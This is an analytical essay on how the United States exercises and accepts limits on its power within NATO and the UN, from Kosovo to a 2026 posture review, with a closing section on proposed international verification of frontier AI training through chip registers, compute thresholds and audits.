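In March 1999 NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia over its repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority. The North Atlantic Council approved broad categories of targets and left the choice of most individual targets to SACEUR, General Wesley Clark. Washington, London and Paris also reviewed sensitive targets, such as those in central Belgrade. Any ally could refuse to let its aircraft strike a target, and Britain reviewed targets for American bombers that flew from British bases. French objections spared some Belgrade bridges and limited strikes in Montenegro, whose government opposed the Yugoslav president.

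The American air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, complained that the allies had prevented him from hitting Belgrade hard at the start. But Clark also disagreed with Short about targets, and President Clinton reviewed the sensitive ones himself, so some of the restraint was American. The United States could avoid allied review by keeping its stealth aircraft and many cruise missiles on an American-only schedule. On 7 May a B-2 stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy, which American intelligence had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. That November the French defence ministry complained that the Americans had run part of the war outside NATO's procedures.

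The United States had less freedom on the ground, where Clark, as SACEUR, could command allied troops only as far as their governments allowed. On 12 June Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO's forces, and Clark wanted to block the runways. Lieutenant General Michael Jackson, the British officer in charge of NATO's troops in Kosovo, refused and said he would not start a third world war for Clark. London supported Jackson, and Washington did not insist.

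### Article 5 and the dispute over Türkiye

On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks, the allies invoked Article 5 for the first time. The United States accepted NATO surveillance aircraft over its own territory and naval patrols in the Mediterranean, but ran the first Afghan campaign from an American headquarters in Florida. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said the mission should determine the coalition.

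American officials who remembered Kosovo did not want nineteen governments discussing targets. Few allies could move and supply forces in Central Asia, but this does not explain why Washington also dealt separately with those that could, such as Britain. Although Article 5 was a general rule, each ally negotiated its own part in the war with the United States.

In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium held up NATO's plans to defend Türkiye, arguing that planning would treat war with Iraq as inevitable while UN inspectors were still working. Türkiye became the first ally to call for consultations under Article 4, which any member can do when it feels threatened. Six days later the Defence Planning Committee approved the plans without France, and surveillance aircraft and Dutch Patriot air-defence missiles soon followed.

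Türkiye then refused to let the United States send about 62,000 troops across Turkish territory into northern Iraq. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for the deployment, but 19 deputies abstained, which left the motion three votes short of a majority of those present. The French, German and Belgian objection had only delayed some defensive equipment by about a month, while the Turkish vote closed one of two planned invasion routes. Türkiye could block the route without a vote in NATO because it controlled the territory.

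### National limits in Afghanistan

NATO took over the international force in Kabul in August 2003 and gradually extended it across Afghanistan. By 2011 the force had about 130,000 troops, some 90,000 of them American. Governments set national rules, called "caveats", on where their troops could go and what they could do. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the calmer north. A NATO commander who wanted to move a contingent often had to wait for its officers to consult their capital.

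In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared these controls across countries to explain why some governments restricted their troops much more than others. They found that how a country made decisions at home mattered most. Coalition governments usually imposed tighter limits because each party had to agree, and left-leaning coalitions were stricter than right-leaning ones. Where one president or prime minister controlled the deployment, the limits depended more on that leader's views and experience.

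France supports their argument. President Chirac kept most French troops around Kabul, but his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, sent them to more dangerous areas in 2008. Public opinion does not explain this change well, because the French public still disliked the war. Differences in danger do not explain the pattern well either, since governments chose where to send their troops partly to avoid danger.

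Caveats gave allies control over their own soldiers but little influence over the war. Washington decided on the 2009 increase in American troops after its own review. In February 2020 it signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban that no other ally was party to. A year later the NATO mission had about 9,600 troops, of whom 2,500 were American. When President Biden announced in April 2021 that the American troops would leave, the other allies decided to leave too. Britain asked whether others would stay and found too little support. The United States supplied only about a quarter of the soldiers, but it could end the mission because the other allies depended on its aircraft, intelligence and protection.

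### Libya

France and Britain pressed for intervention in Libya in March 2011, while the Obama administration was reluctant. The United States led the opening strikes, handed command to NATO at the end of the month and then withdrew most of its strike aircraft. A Canadian general ran the operation, and Europeans flew most of the later attacks. Germany, which had abstained on the UN resolution authorising force, took its crews off NATO's surveillance aircraft.

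Europeans had pushed a hesitant United States into the war in Libya, which is better evidence of their influence than most Cold War cases offer. But they depended on the United States for most of the aerial refuelling and surveillance, and some ran short of precision bombs. In June 2011 Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, complained that an air operations centre built for more than 300 flights a day was struggling to launch about 150. *The Future of the Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites his warning that Americans would lose their "appetite and patience" for allies unwilling to defend themselves.

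### The Hague, Greenland and the war on Iran

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave NATO a common enemy again and led Finland and Sweden to join. Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025 and demanded much higher European defence spending. At The Hague that June, the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military needs and 1.5 percent for related items such as infrastructure. Spain approved the declaration but said it could meet its military targets with 2.1 percent. The allies made the pledge partly to have the United States reaffirm Article 5, which was already a treaty obligation. RUSI considers that reaffirmation the summit's most significant result.

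Trump also wanted to take over Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. In January 2026 he threatened eight European allies with tariffs over it, then withdrew the threat after talks with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general. The alliance's rules gave Denmark little protection. Denmark could veto a Council decision, but Trump was not seeking one, and the allies could hardly use an American-led command against the United States. By November the United States, Denmark and Greenland had signed a defence agreement. In *NATO 3.0*, Taussig (2026) hopes that the agreement has ended American calls for ownership of Greenland.

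American aircraft relied on bases in Europe during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, so European governments could refuse access. The United States had not consulted them beforehand. Italy raised legal objections and Britain hesitated before confirming that American forces could use its bases, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At a meeting in June, Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, called the refusals "shameful" and announced his review of American forces in Europe. The refusals did not stop the war, but they led Washington to make guaranteed access one of the review's aims.

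### Colby's plan

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, coined the term "NATO 3.0". In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, he told allied defence ministers in February 2026 that "NATO 1.0" was the Cold War alliance, whose members were serious about defending Europe. "NATO 2.0" followed, he said, when Europeans disarmed and the alliance turned to distant operations. Under NATO 3.0, Europeans would take "primary responsibility" for conventional defence, while the United States would keep extending its nuclear deterrent to them and provide conventional forces "in a more limited and focused fashion".

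Colby argues that American resources are too scarce for the United States to lead everywhere. It puts its own hemisphere and the western Pacific first, and it may have to face several enemies at once. Europe is rich and populous, and it shares a continent with Russia. The United States could not keep a promise to lead Europe's defence while also carrying the main burden elsewhere, and Colby argues that Europeans are safer if they plan without one. He also thinks that alliances weaken when members' responsibilities no longer match their power and interests.

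The plan has some basis in the history Colby cites, since Eisenhower did want Europeans to take over much of their own defence. But the Cold War alliance is a poor model for a smaller American role, because the United States kept around 300,000 troops in Europe for much of that period, nearly four times as many as in 2026. Colby also cites the force goals the allies set at Lisbon, which European governments soon abandoned as too expensive.

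Taussig, who directs the Atlantic Council's transatlantic security programme, agrees that the plan has helped to raise European spending. But she objects that the administration has also damaged confidence in American leadership through the Greenland campaign, uncoordinated troop movements and occasional threats to leave NATO. She finds the administration's objectives unclear and argues that any new design must centre on Russia. Colby could answer that decades of gentler American requests had produced little. That may explain the pressure over spending, but it does not justify the demand for Danish territory.

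RUSI warns that the division of labour itself could make the American nuclear promise less believable, even if the United States never changed it. Fewer American conventional forces would leave gaps in the options between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons, and both allies and enemies might take the cuts as a sign that the United States cares less about Europe. Helmut Schmidt raised a similar worry in his London speech of 1977. Colby's plan depends on European forces filling those gaps before American forces leave.

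### Fewer American forces, different commanders

The first large American cuts were to forces mostly outside Europe. Under the NATO Force Model, members list the forces they would provide within 10, 30 and 180 days of a major crisis. In May 2026, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the United States planned to cut its contribution by one-third to one-half. On 3 June, the United States told its allies that it would no longer supply several kinds of forces, including an aircraft carrier and its support ships, refuelling planes and dozens of fighters.

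A month later General Alexus Grynkewich, the American SACEUR, said that Europeans had "largely filled the gaps" within weeks, according to ABC News' *NATO commander* (2026). Britain, for instance, put a second aircraft carrier and F-35 fighters at higher readiness. Where Europeans had no equivalent, Grynkewich was looking for other ways to achieve the same effect but gave no details. He spoke days before a summit in Ankara, when both sides wanted good news. Higher readiness makes existing ships and aircraft available sooner but does not add any, so the gaps he did not explain how to fill are probably the most important.

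Europeans also received more senior posts. In February the allies agreed that European officers would lead all three Joint Force Commands, the headquarters that would run NATO's regional defence plans in a war. On 24 September General Nick Perry became the first British officer to lead the command in Norfolk, Virginia, according to NATO (2026). The February agreement also gave the United States the maritime command, which Britain had held.

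| Post | Responsibility | Leadership before | Leadership under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACEUR | All NATO operations | United States | United States |
| Joint Force Command Norfolk | The Atlantic and the High North | United States | Britain |
| Joint Force Command Naples | The Mediterranean and south-east Europe | United States | Italy |
| Joint Force Command Brunssum | Central Europe | A European ally | Germany and Poland in turn |
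| Air and land commands | Air and land forces across the alliance | United States | United States |
| Maritime command | Naval forces across the alliance | Britain | United States |

The changes give Europeans more practice in planning and running large operations, which they would need if the Americans left. But the three regional commanders still answer to SACEUR, and Americans now lead the air, land and naval commands that would supply them with forces. So far, the United States has reduced its share of the forces more than its share of the command.

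### The posture review in December 2026

Hegseth's review covers the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe and the bases they use. In August, Colby's office sent the allies a questionnaire about spending, strategy, procurement and their support for American foreign policy. The office also asked whether they would give American forces unfettered access to bases and airspace, and the depth of the cuts would depend on how well the allies responded, according to ABC News' *US defense review presses NATO allies* (2026). Colby told the North Atlantic Council on 27 August that he had "no preconceived fixed goal" and wanted to hear from its members. European officials wondered whether this was a real consultation, a gesture or a negotiating tactic, according to Reuters' *Pentagon policy chief tells NATO allies U.S. wants European-led defense of continent* (2026).

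The expected cut then shrank. In September, NBC reported options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 troops, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). By late November, allies expected to lose about 5,000, mostly from Germany, while Poland might gain some, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027*. A Radio Free Europe report cited in Infokava's *Rubio warns at NATO of rising risk the war will spread* put the likely cut at 5,000 to 10,000, with five scenarios still under discussion.

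Washington missed its deadline of 1 December and told the allies to expect the results in 2027. Rutte said around then that the United States had not made a final decision and that the timing and conclusions were up to Washington. The allies had answered the questionnaire and attended the consultations, but they had no vote on the outcome because the consensus rule covers what the allies do together, and American troop deployments are a national decision.

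Officials had prepared the larger figures as options, and no one has shown that Hegseth or Trump had chosen them, so it is unclear whether the allies deserve credit for the smaller number. Higher European spending and better relations with Washington are among the explanations in the press. Budget problems could also explain the delay, as could the American effort to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine, because announcing a withdrawal would weaken the West's position in those talks.

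Congress gave the allies some help with a law for fiscal year 2026 that required the Pentagon to consult it before reducing the number of American troops in Europe below 76,000. If 80,000 is the right starting figure, even a cut of 5,000 would trigger that requirement. But Großwald points out that it applied only to funds for that fiscal year, which ended on 30 September.

### Less contribution and less control

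Afghanistan and Libya show that a leader's control depends more on which assets it provides than on how many. Even small American contributions gave the United States a decisive say because the other allies could not replace them. The drawdown should reduce American control if Europeans buy their own refuelling aircraft, satellites and long-range weapons. If the United States withdraws mostly infantry and keeps the satellites and the senior commands, it could save money and lose very little control.

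American control may even grow during the transition, because Europeans who still need the remaining forces have reason to please the government that is deciding whether to withdraw them. According to diplomats cited by Infokava, uncertainty about American support has discouraged European governments from using their right to request Article 4 consultations, even though Russia has threatened Bulgaria, Romania and Poland and its drones have entered allied airspace.

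This leverage has limits, because the United States also needs Europe. Colby called the continent a "critical node" for sending American forces elsewhere, and the dispute over Iran showed that Washington suffers when host countries hesitate. Each time Europeans replace what the United States has cut, the next threat also worries them less. Late in the process, the United States might choose to give up influence. According to Kyiv Post, American officials have said that if Europeans have not built a European-led NATO by 2027, the United States could leave the Force Model and the process that sets each ally's military targets. It would then have less say over what European armies buy and prepare for.

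The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Making defence European again* argues that Colby's transfer of burdens is necessary but insufficient, because Europeans would still depend on Americans to command the forces they had paid for. The paper proposes grouping European states around the three Joint Force Commands. Each commander would answer both to NATO and to the governments in the group, much as American generals already hold both NATO and national posts. Those governments would agree in advance which forces and plans the commander could activate without new political approval, so a region could fight even if the United States or another member blocked a decision in the North Atlantic Council. The European Union would provide money and political support.

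This is far less ambitious than reviving the European Defence Community. The paper argues against counting on a single EU army in the near future, because national governments remain accountable for sending soldiers to war and an EU force would leave out Britain, Norway and Canada. It acknowledges that regional groups would duplicate some staff and weaken the alliance's political unity. It also assumes that the United States will cooperate with the restructuring, and acknowledges that a hostile Washington would be a different problem.

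Governments may find it hardest to delegate authority in advance. Auerswald and Saideman's findings suggest that coalition governments would attach the tightest conditions. Germany almost always has a coalition government, and it is due to share command of the central region. Afghanistan may be a poor guide, since German voters did not think a defeat there would endanger Germany. A Russian attack on Poland or Lithuania would be much closer, and German governments gave NATO commanders considerable authority when the threat was the Soviet army. But those commanders had several hundred thousand American troops behind them, and a German government that gave a European commander the same authority could not count on that support.

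## Why a strong state accepts limits: explanations and statistical tests

Although the United States could have defended western Europe through separate treaties with each country, in 1949 it joined a single alliance in which Luxembourg could block a common decision. Political scientists broadly agree that the weaker states consented to American leadership, but they disagree about why the United States wanted that consent and whether the institutions then constrained it.

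### Restraint in return for consent

Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, starts with a state that has just won a major war and is much stronger than the others, but cannot count on staying so. It can dominate them, withdraw, or try to build an order that they will support. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and they will cooperate only grudgingly until the strong state eases both fears. By accepting rules that bind it, the strong state gives up some freedom to use its power but gains cooperation without coercion. If this is right, the institutions should outlast the threat that brought their members together.

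When Ikenberry wrote in the late 1990s, NATO had already outlived the Soviet Union by several years. Neorealists, who explain alliances mainly by threats and the balance of power, had expected its influence to decline. NATO's survival supports Ikenberry's theory, but it doesn't show that the rules restrained the United States, which might keep an alliance simply because leading it is useful and requires little sacrifice. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which the leader gave up something it wanted. One small example is from 1999, when French objections spared bridges in Belgrade from NATO bombing.

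Weber (1992), in *Shaping the postwar balance of power*, asks why NATO took the form it did. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against a strong enemy, but it predicts little about how they will organise the alliance. He rates NATO low as a multilateral organisation, because the United States held most of the decision-making power, but high as an institution of multilateralism, because an attack on any member's border counted as an attack on all. He argues that NATO took this form because American leaders thought a world with several centres of power would be safer than one divided in two. They therefore wanted western Europe to become strong, even though separate treaties would have given the United States more control at first.

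On this view, the United States should have been willing to share weapons and command as well as promise defence. Eisenhower's willingness to let Europeans have nuclear weapons fits, but the Kennedy administration's tighter control does not. A policy that changed so much with one election probably reflected the preferences of particular presidents, so it cannot support a theory of what dominant states generally do.

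### Institutions as the leader's tools

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, thinks both kinds of explanation give institutions too much credit. He makes five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can hurt others, none can be sure what the others intend, each wants to survive, and each plans strategically for its survival. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power over their rivals as they can get. In his account, states cooperate, but each worries that its partners will cheat or gain more from the deal. He argues that the strongest states therefore shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power.

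Mearsheimer called NATO "essentially an American tool for managing power" against the Soviet threat. With that threat gone, he expected NATO to disappear or reorganise around the new distribution of power. It did neither in any obvious way. It kept its treaty, its consensus rule and its American commander while doubling its membership. He could answer that NATO reorganised around a single superpower, but then almost any surviving NATO would fit his prediction, which makes it very hard to disprove.

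Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, ask why governments would invest in institutions that had so little effect. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer more congenial ideas. Ruggie (1995) replies that American officials had institutional aims from the start in their policy towards the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them over the objections of realists at home. Keohane and Martin's question and Ruggie's reply make it hard to believe that institutions are useless. They are weaker against the claim that institutions are American tools, because a state would also invest in institutions that served its own ends.

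Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how weaker states can join an institution voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. Suppose a small country values its situation at 50 points. Two larger neighbours then form a bloc, which reduces that value to 20 if the country stays out and 30 if it joins. The country joins, though it would have preferred to keep its original situation, which is no longer possible. Gruber calls the neighbours' ability to proceed without it "go-it-alone power". One of his main cases is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had obtained one.

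Gruber's argument is a serious problem for Ikenberry, who treats consent as a sign that the leader has offered something worth having. The history of each institution can help decide between the two arguments. The United States created COMSAT and ordered a satellite before the Intelsat agreement existed, so European governments faced roughly the choice Gruber describes. But there is little reason to think they would have preferred a world without communications satellites. NATO fits Gruber's argument less well, because in 1948 the Europeans were asking for an American commitment and the Americans were reluctant to give one.

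### Ordinary rules and exceptional pressure

Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), accepts that formal rules matter and that the leading state sometimes gets around them. In his theory, a leader that kept losing on matters it considered vital would leave, making the institution worth less to everyone. Weaker members therefore let it use staff and private pressure to get its way on those matters, in return for a real share in ordinary decisions. The leader has to use this privilege sparingly, or the others will stop trusting the institution.

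Some of Stone's evidence comes from *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), which uses monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. The IMF enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries that had influence with rich governments. Stone measured that influence by American aid, membership in organisations of former colonies, and voting in the United Nations.

The removal of José Bustani from the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2002 looks like the same kind of exception. But the stakes may seem high in hindsight only because the United States intervened. A fair test needs a measure of the stakes that does not depend on what the dominant state did.

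### Bargaining with a state that can act alone

In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) models bargaining between a superpower and other states with a veto. He finds that the ability to act outside the Council helps the superpower win agreements that those states would otherwise block, but usually not the agreement it wants most.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the Council can choose any policy towards a hostile government from 0 (no action) to 100 (overwhelming force). The leader gains one point for every step up the scale. Another permanent member, the partner, most prefers mild sanctions, at 20. It scores 100 points there and loses one for each step away in either direction.

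If the leader cannot act alone, a veto leaves the policy at 0, where the partner scores 80. The partner will therefore accept no policy above 40, the point where it again scores 80.

Now suppose the leader can act alone. Without the partner's help it can achieve only 80 on the scale, and the effort subtracts 30 points, so it would score 50. The partner would score 40.

| Outcome | Policy | Leader's score | Partner's score |
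|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Leader acts alone | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Lowest deal the leader accepts | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Deal in the middle | 65 | 65 | 55 |
| Highest deal the partner accepts | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Both sides will accept any policy from 50 to 80. The partner would veto all of these if the leader had no alternative, yet even the highest is well short of the 100 the leader wants.

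The result depends on the threat being believable. If the leader lost 90 points by acting alone, it would end up with minus 10, which is worse than doing nothing, and the partner could safely go back to refusing anything above 40. Both sides can also end up worse off if the partner misjudges the leader's loss. Suppose the leader would lose 30 points by acting alone, but the partner thinks it would lose 60. The partner offers a policy of 30, expecting the leader to prefer this to the 20 points it could get alone. The leader refuses and acts alone, which leaves it with 50 points and the partner with 40. A deal at 65 would have given them 65 and 55. Voeten finds that such uncertainty can produce unilateral action that both sides would rather have avoided.

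The partner also has leverage if the leader values approval for its own sake. If approval is worth 10 points to the leader, it will accept a policy worth as little as 40 points instead of insisting on one worth 50. The leader may therefore ask for less than it could take by force.

The negotiations over Iraq in 2003 may have failed because of a mistake about American resolve, or because the French government found endorsing the war worse than watching it happen. If endorsement leaves the partner 40 points worse off in the example, it will accept nothing above 40 while the leader still insists on 50, so no deal is possible even when each side understands the other perfectly.

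### Why approval has value

In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson tries to explain why a state that can win without help would value an international organisation's approval. He argues that going through the organisation gives information to two foreign audiences.

Foreign leaders want to know whether the strong state has limited aims. Its assurances are weak evidence, because an aggressive state would give them too. But seeking the Council's approval limits what the state can do, takes time and effort, and exposes its conduct to scrutiny. A state with large ambitions would be less willing to accept these burdens, so accepting them is some evidence of limited aims.

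Foreign voters know less about the policy and have little reason to study it. When governments with varied interests approve it, voters can infer that it probably serves more than one country. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Approval from a coalition of like-minded states is much less informative, because its members would probably have agreed anyway.

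Thompson uses the Gulf War of 1990–91 as his main case. The United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions, the last of which authorised force on 29 November 1990. Almost 40 countries sent military or medical personnel. American forces did most of the fighting, and the coalition was a considerable military burden, so practical help does not explain why the United States went to the Council. President Bush and his advisers said they wanted political advantages, including better relations with Moscow and less risk of anti-American terrorism.

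The size of the coalition is weaker evidence than it looks that the Council's resolution won support. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait made the largest payments to the United States, about $16.8 billion and $16.1 billion, but Saudi Arabia was in danger and Kuwait was under occupation, so both would surely have paid without a resolution. Japan's $10 billion and Germany's $6.5 billion are better evidence. Iraq had also plainly invaded a neighbour, so the United States would have had more sympathy than in 2003 whatever the Council did.

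Approval may also matter because it helps other states coordinate. A government that wants to resist the United States will hesitate to do so alone, and when the Council refuses approval, all such governments learn at once that others object. The Gulf War fits this explanation about as well as it fits Thompson's.

His explanation also requires the Council to be reasonably independent, because foreign voters learn little from an endorsement that the leader has paid for. After Yemen voted against the use of force in November 1990, the United States cut aid to the country.

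### What a temporary seat is worth

Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot run again immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether the United States pays for these members' votes. Their data cover American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, a total of 5,425 country-years. Countries that win seats tend to get more aid even when they are not on the Council, so the study compared each country's aid during its term with its own aid at other times. It also controlled for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends.

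American aid rose by 59 percent when a country joined the Council. For a country receiving the sample's average of about $26 million a year, that would be about $16 million more. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

The variation between years is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the years with the least coverage, but nearly 170 percent more in the years with the most. When they also controlled for national income, which removed more than a quarter of their observations, the increase in the years with the most coverage fell to about 110 percent. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could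 hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

The timing also suggests payment for votes. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and fell most of the way back afterwards. If serving on the Council had simply made a country's needs better known, aid should have stayed high for longer.

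The average increase in aid from UN agencies was only 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, though it reached 53 percent in the busiest years. Kuziemko and Werker trace the effect mainly to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

Stone's theory needs an independent measure of stakes, which news coverage provides, and the results fit his prediction that influence appears mainly when a decision matters to the leading state. They fit less well with the view that the Council makes no difference. Vreeland and Dreher conclude from such favours that powerful countries care enough about the Council to offer its elected members bribes and rewards.

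The size of the payments is hard to explain by the voting rules alone. By a standard index of voting power that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each permanent member has 19.6 percent of the power in the Council, and each temporary member has less than 0.2 percent. A temporary member's vote should therefore be cheap, since it so rarely decides the outcome. But if the leader wants to persuade foreign voters, as Thompson argues, a broad majority is worth more to it than the nine votes it needs, so the extra votes are worth paying for.

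### Loans and loan conditions

The United States can give bilateral aid as it likes, but it has only about a sixth of the votes in the IMF and cannot approve a loan alone. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland tested whether temporary Council members nevertheless do better there. Using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, they found that members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, after allowing for economic and political differences between countries. They also found some evidence that members' programmes came with fewer conditions.

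*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same three economists, uses better data on conditions, covering up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions. In another 2009 study, the three found that members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

Paying through the IMF appeals to a leader because it spreads the cost among other shareholders and is less visible to voters who would object to rewarding an unfriendly government. It also makes the leader's role harder to prove, because other large shareholders, such as Britain and France, sit on the Council too and may want the same votes.

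A lender may also favour American partners without an American request. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan, in *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), examined the policy reforms that the World Bank required from borrowers. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN had to make fewer reforms, and on less demanding subjects. But Clark and Dolan found no evidence that these countries were trading votes for American intervention. They think the Bank's staff design programmes to suit American preferences. If so, Stone's account, in which the leading state intervenes only occasionally, leaves out some of its influence, because staff who know its wishes can follow them routinely.

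Money also affects who gets onto the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election. This does not undermine the American aid results, because Kuziemko and Werker left out rich countries and compared each remaining country with itself over time. It is more of a problem for Thompson's argument, which depends on the Council's members being fairly representative of the world.

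### From lending to security

The aid and loan studies are good evidence that the United States values Council votes and can influence bodies in which it lacks a majority. They do not show how many votes the money changed. A government that got extra aid might have supported the American position anyway, and the aid might have been a reward for a friend. The size of the American effect may also have changed, since the data on it end in 2001 and the United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025.

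Security institutions rarely produce enough comparable decisions for this kind of analysis. The IMF has made hundreds of loans, whereas NATO has invoked Article 5 once. Vote counts also understate refusals, because leaders tend to withdraw proposals that would fail. In 2003 the United States and Britain never put their last Iraq resolution to a vote, so a count of Security Council votes would miss one of the clearest refusals in the Council's history. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) links a seat to increased security and reduced conflict, but a benefit to members does not show whether they restrained anyone.

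The risks also differ. If a borrower breaks its promises, the IMF can withhold the next payment, but Mearsheimer points out that cheating on a military agreement can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheater to win a decisive victory. Members of a weapons inspectorate may therefore be much less willing than members of the IMF to tolerate exceptions for the leader, and the leader may be much less willing to accept an unfavourable decision.

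Some influence does not appear in spending or voting records. For example, the United States reportedly used UNSCOM's relay system, which required neither a favourable vote nor a payment to another government.

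## Designs for international oversight of frontier AI training, 2023–2026

An international overseer of frontier AI training would spend most of its time on American companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. The United States would therefore have the most secrets to protect from the overseer, and the best alternative to taking part if it disliked the rules. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this since 2023, but governments have adopted none.

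### What an overseer would watch

Chips are the easiest part of AI training to monitor because few companies make them or buy them in bulk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a register of advanced AI chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would visit a random sample of sites to check that the chips were at their registered locations. They could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer, which would arrive late if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

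An overseer would also want to know how large each training run is. Regulators measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. By 2024, 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Regulators rely on this measure because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it. The measure becomes less useful if developers find ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, or to spread a run across many sites. Belfield accepts that either change would weaken the case for all his proposals.

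Training runs are harder to monitor than chips because an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. One proposed method is to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an undeclared run may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

Tests of the models themselves look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In these tests, the overseer depends heavily on the company. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. An evaluator who works inside the company during training can see a dangerous ability appear, while one who arrives just before release may find that the company has already been using the model for months. The analyst Poe Zhao says in The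 Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside the company.

### What verification can establish

The most recent survey is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, then examines how governments can turn general goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "train AI safely" is too vague to check, but "this data centre ran no training job above 10²⁷ operations in March" might be specific enough. The survey also discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches that could work together.

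Oversight includes audits and inspections. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, adds legal protection for employees who report violations and warns that company self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Manufacturers could also equip the infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres, with monitoring features.

Cryptographic proof is the least familiar approach. An American company that has promised its model fails an agreed test of bioweapons knowledge could run the test privately, then give a Chinese inspector the score and cryptographic evidence that the right test ran on the right model. The inspector would never see the model. Lawfare describes these techniques as the product of decades of research, and some recent chips already support a limited version for less sensitive work. But a proof covers only the model the company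 submits, so it would not reveal a second model in an undeclared data centre. The same kind of gap let Iraq hide its nuclear programme from the IAEA.

Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that nobody should have to take a developer's records on trust, and favours safety tests that third parties run and others can repeat. Proof could also help politically, since a Chinese company could show compliance without letting American auditors see its model. But someone would still have to choose the tests, and governments could argue about American influence over that choice instead.

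Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, inspectors could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if governments made a serious effort, and could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible because governments have not yet made that effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

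Limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on training, because developing a new algorithm may need only a few people and modest computers, and so leave less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher concedes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

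None of this work settles who would run the oversight body. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future research how an international institution should make its core decisions and distribute power among nations.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect countries' regulation of AI companies and certify the countries that met minimum international standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization oversees countries' aviation rules. National regulators would oversee the companies, but the organization could also monitor them directly for governments that wanted help.

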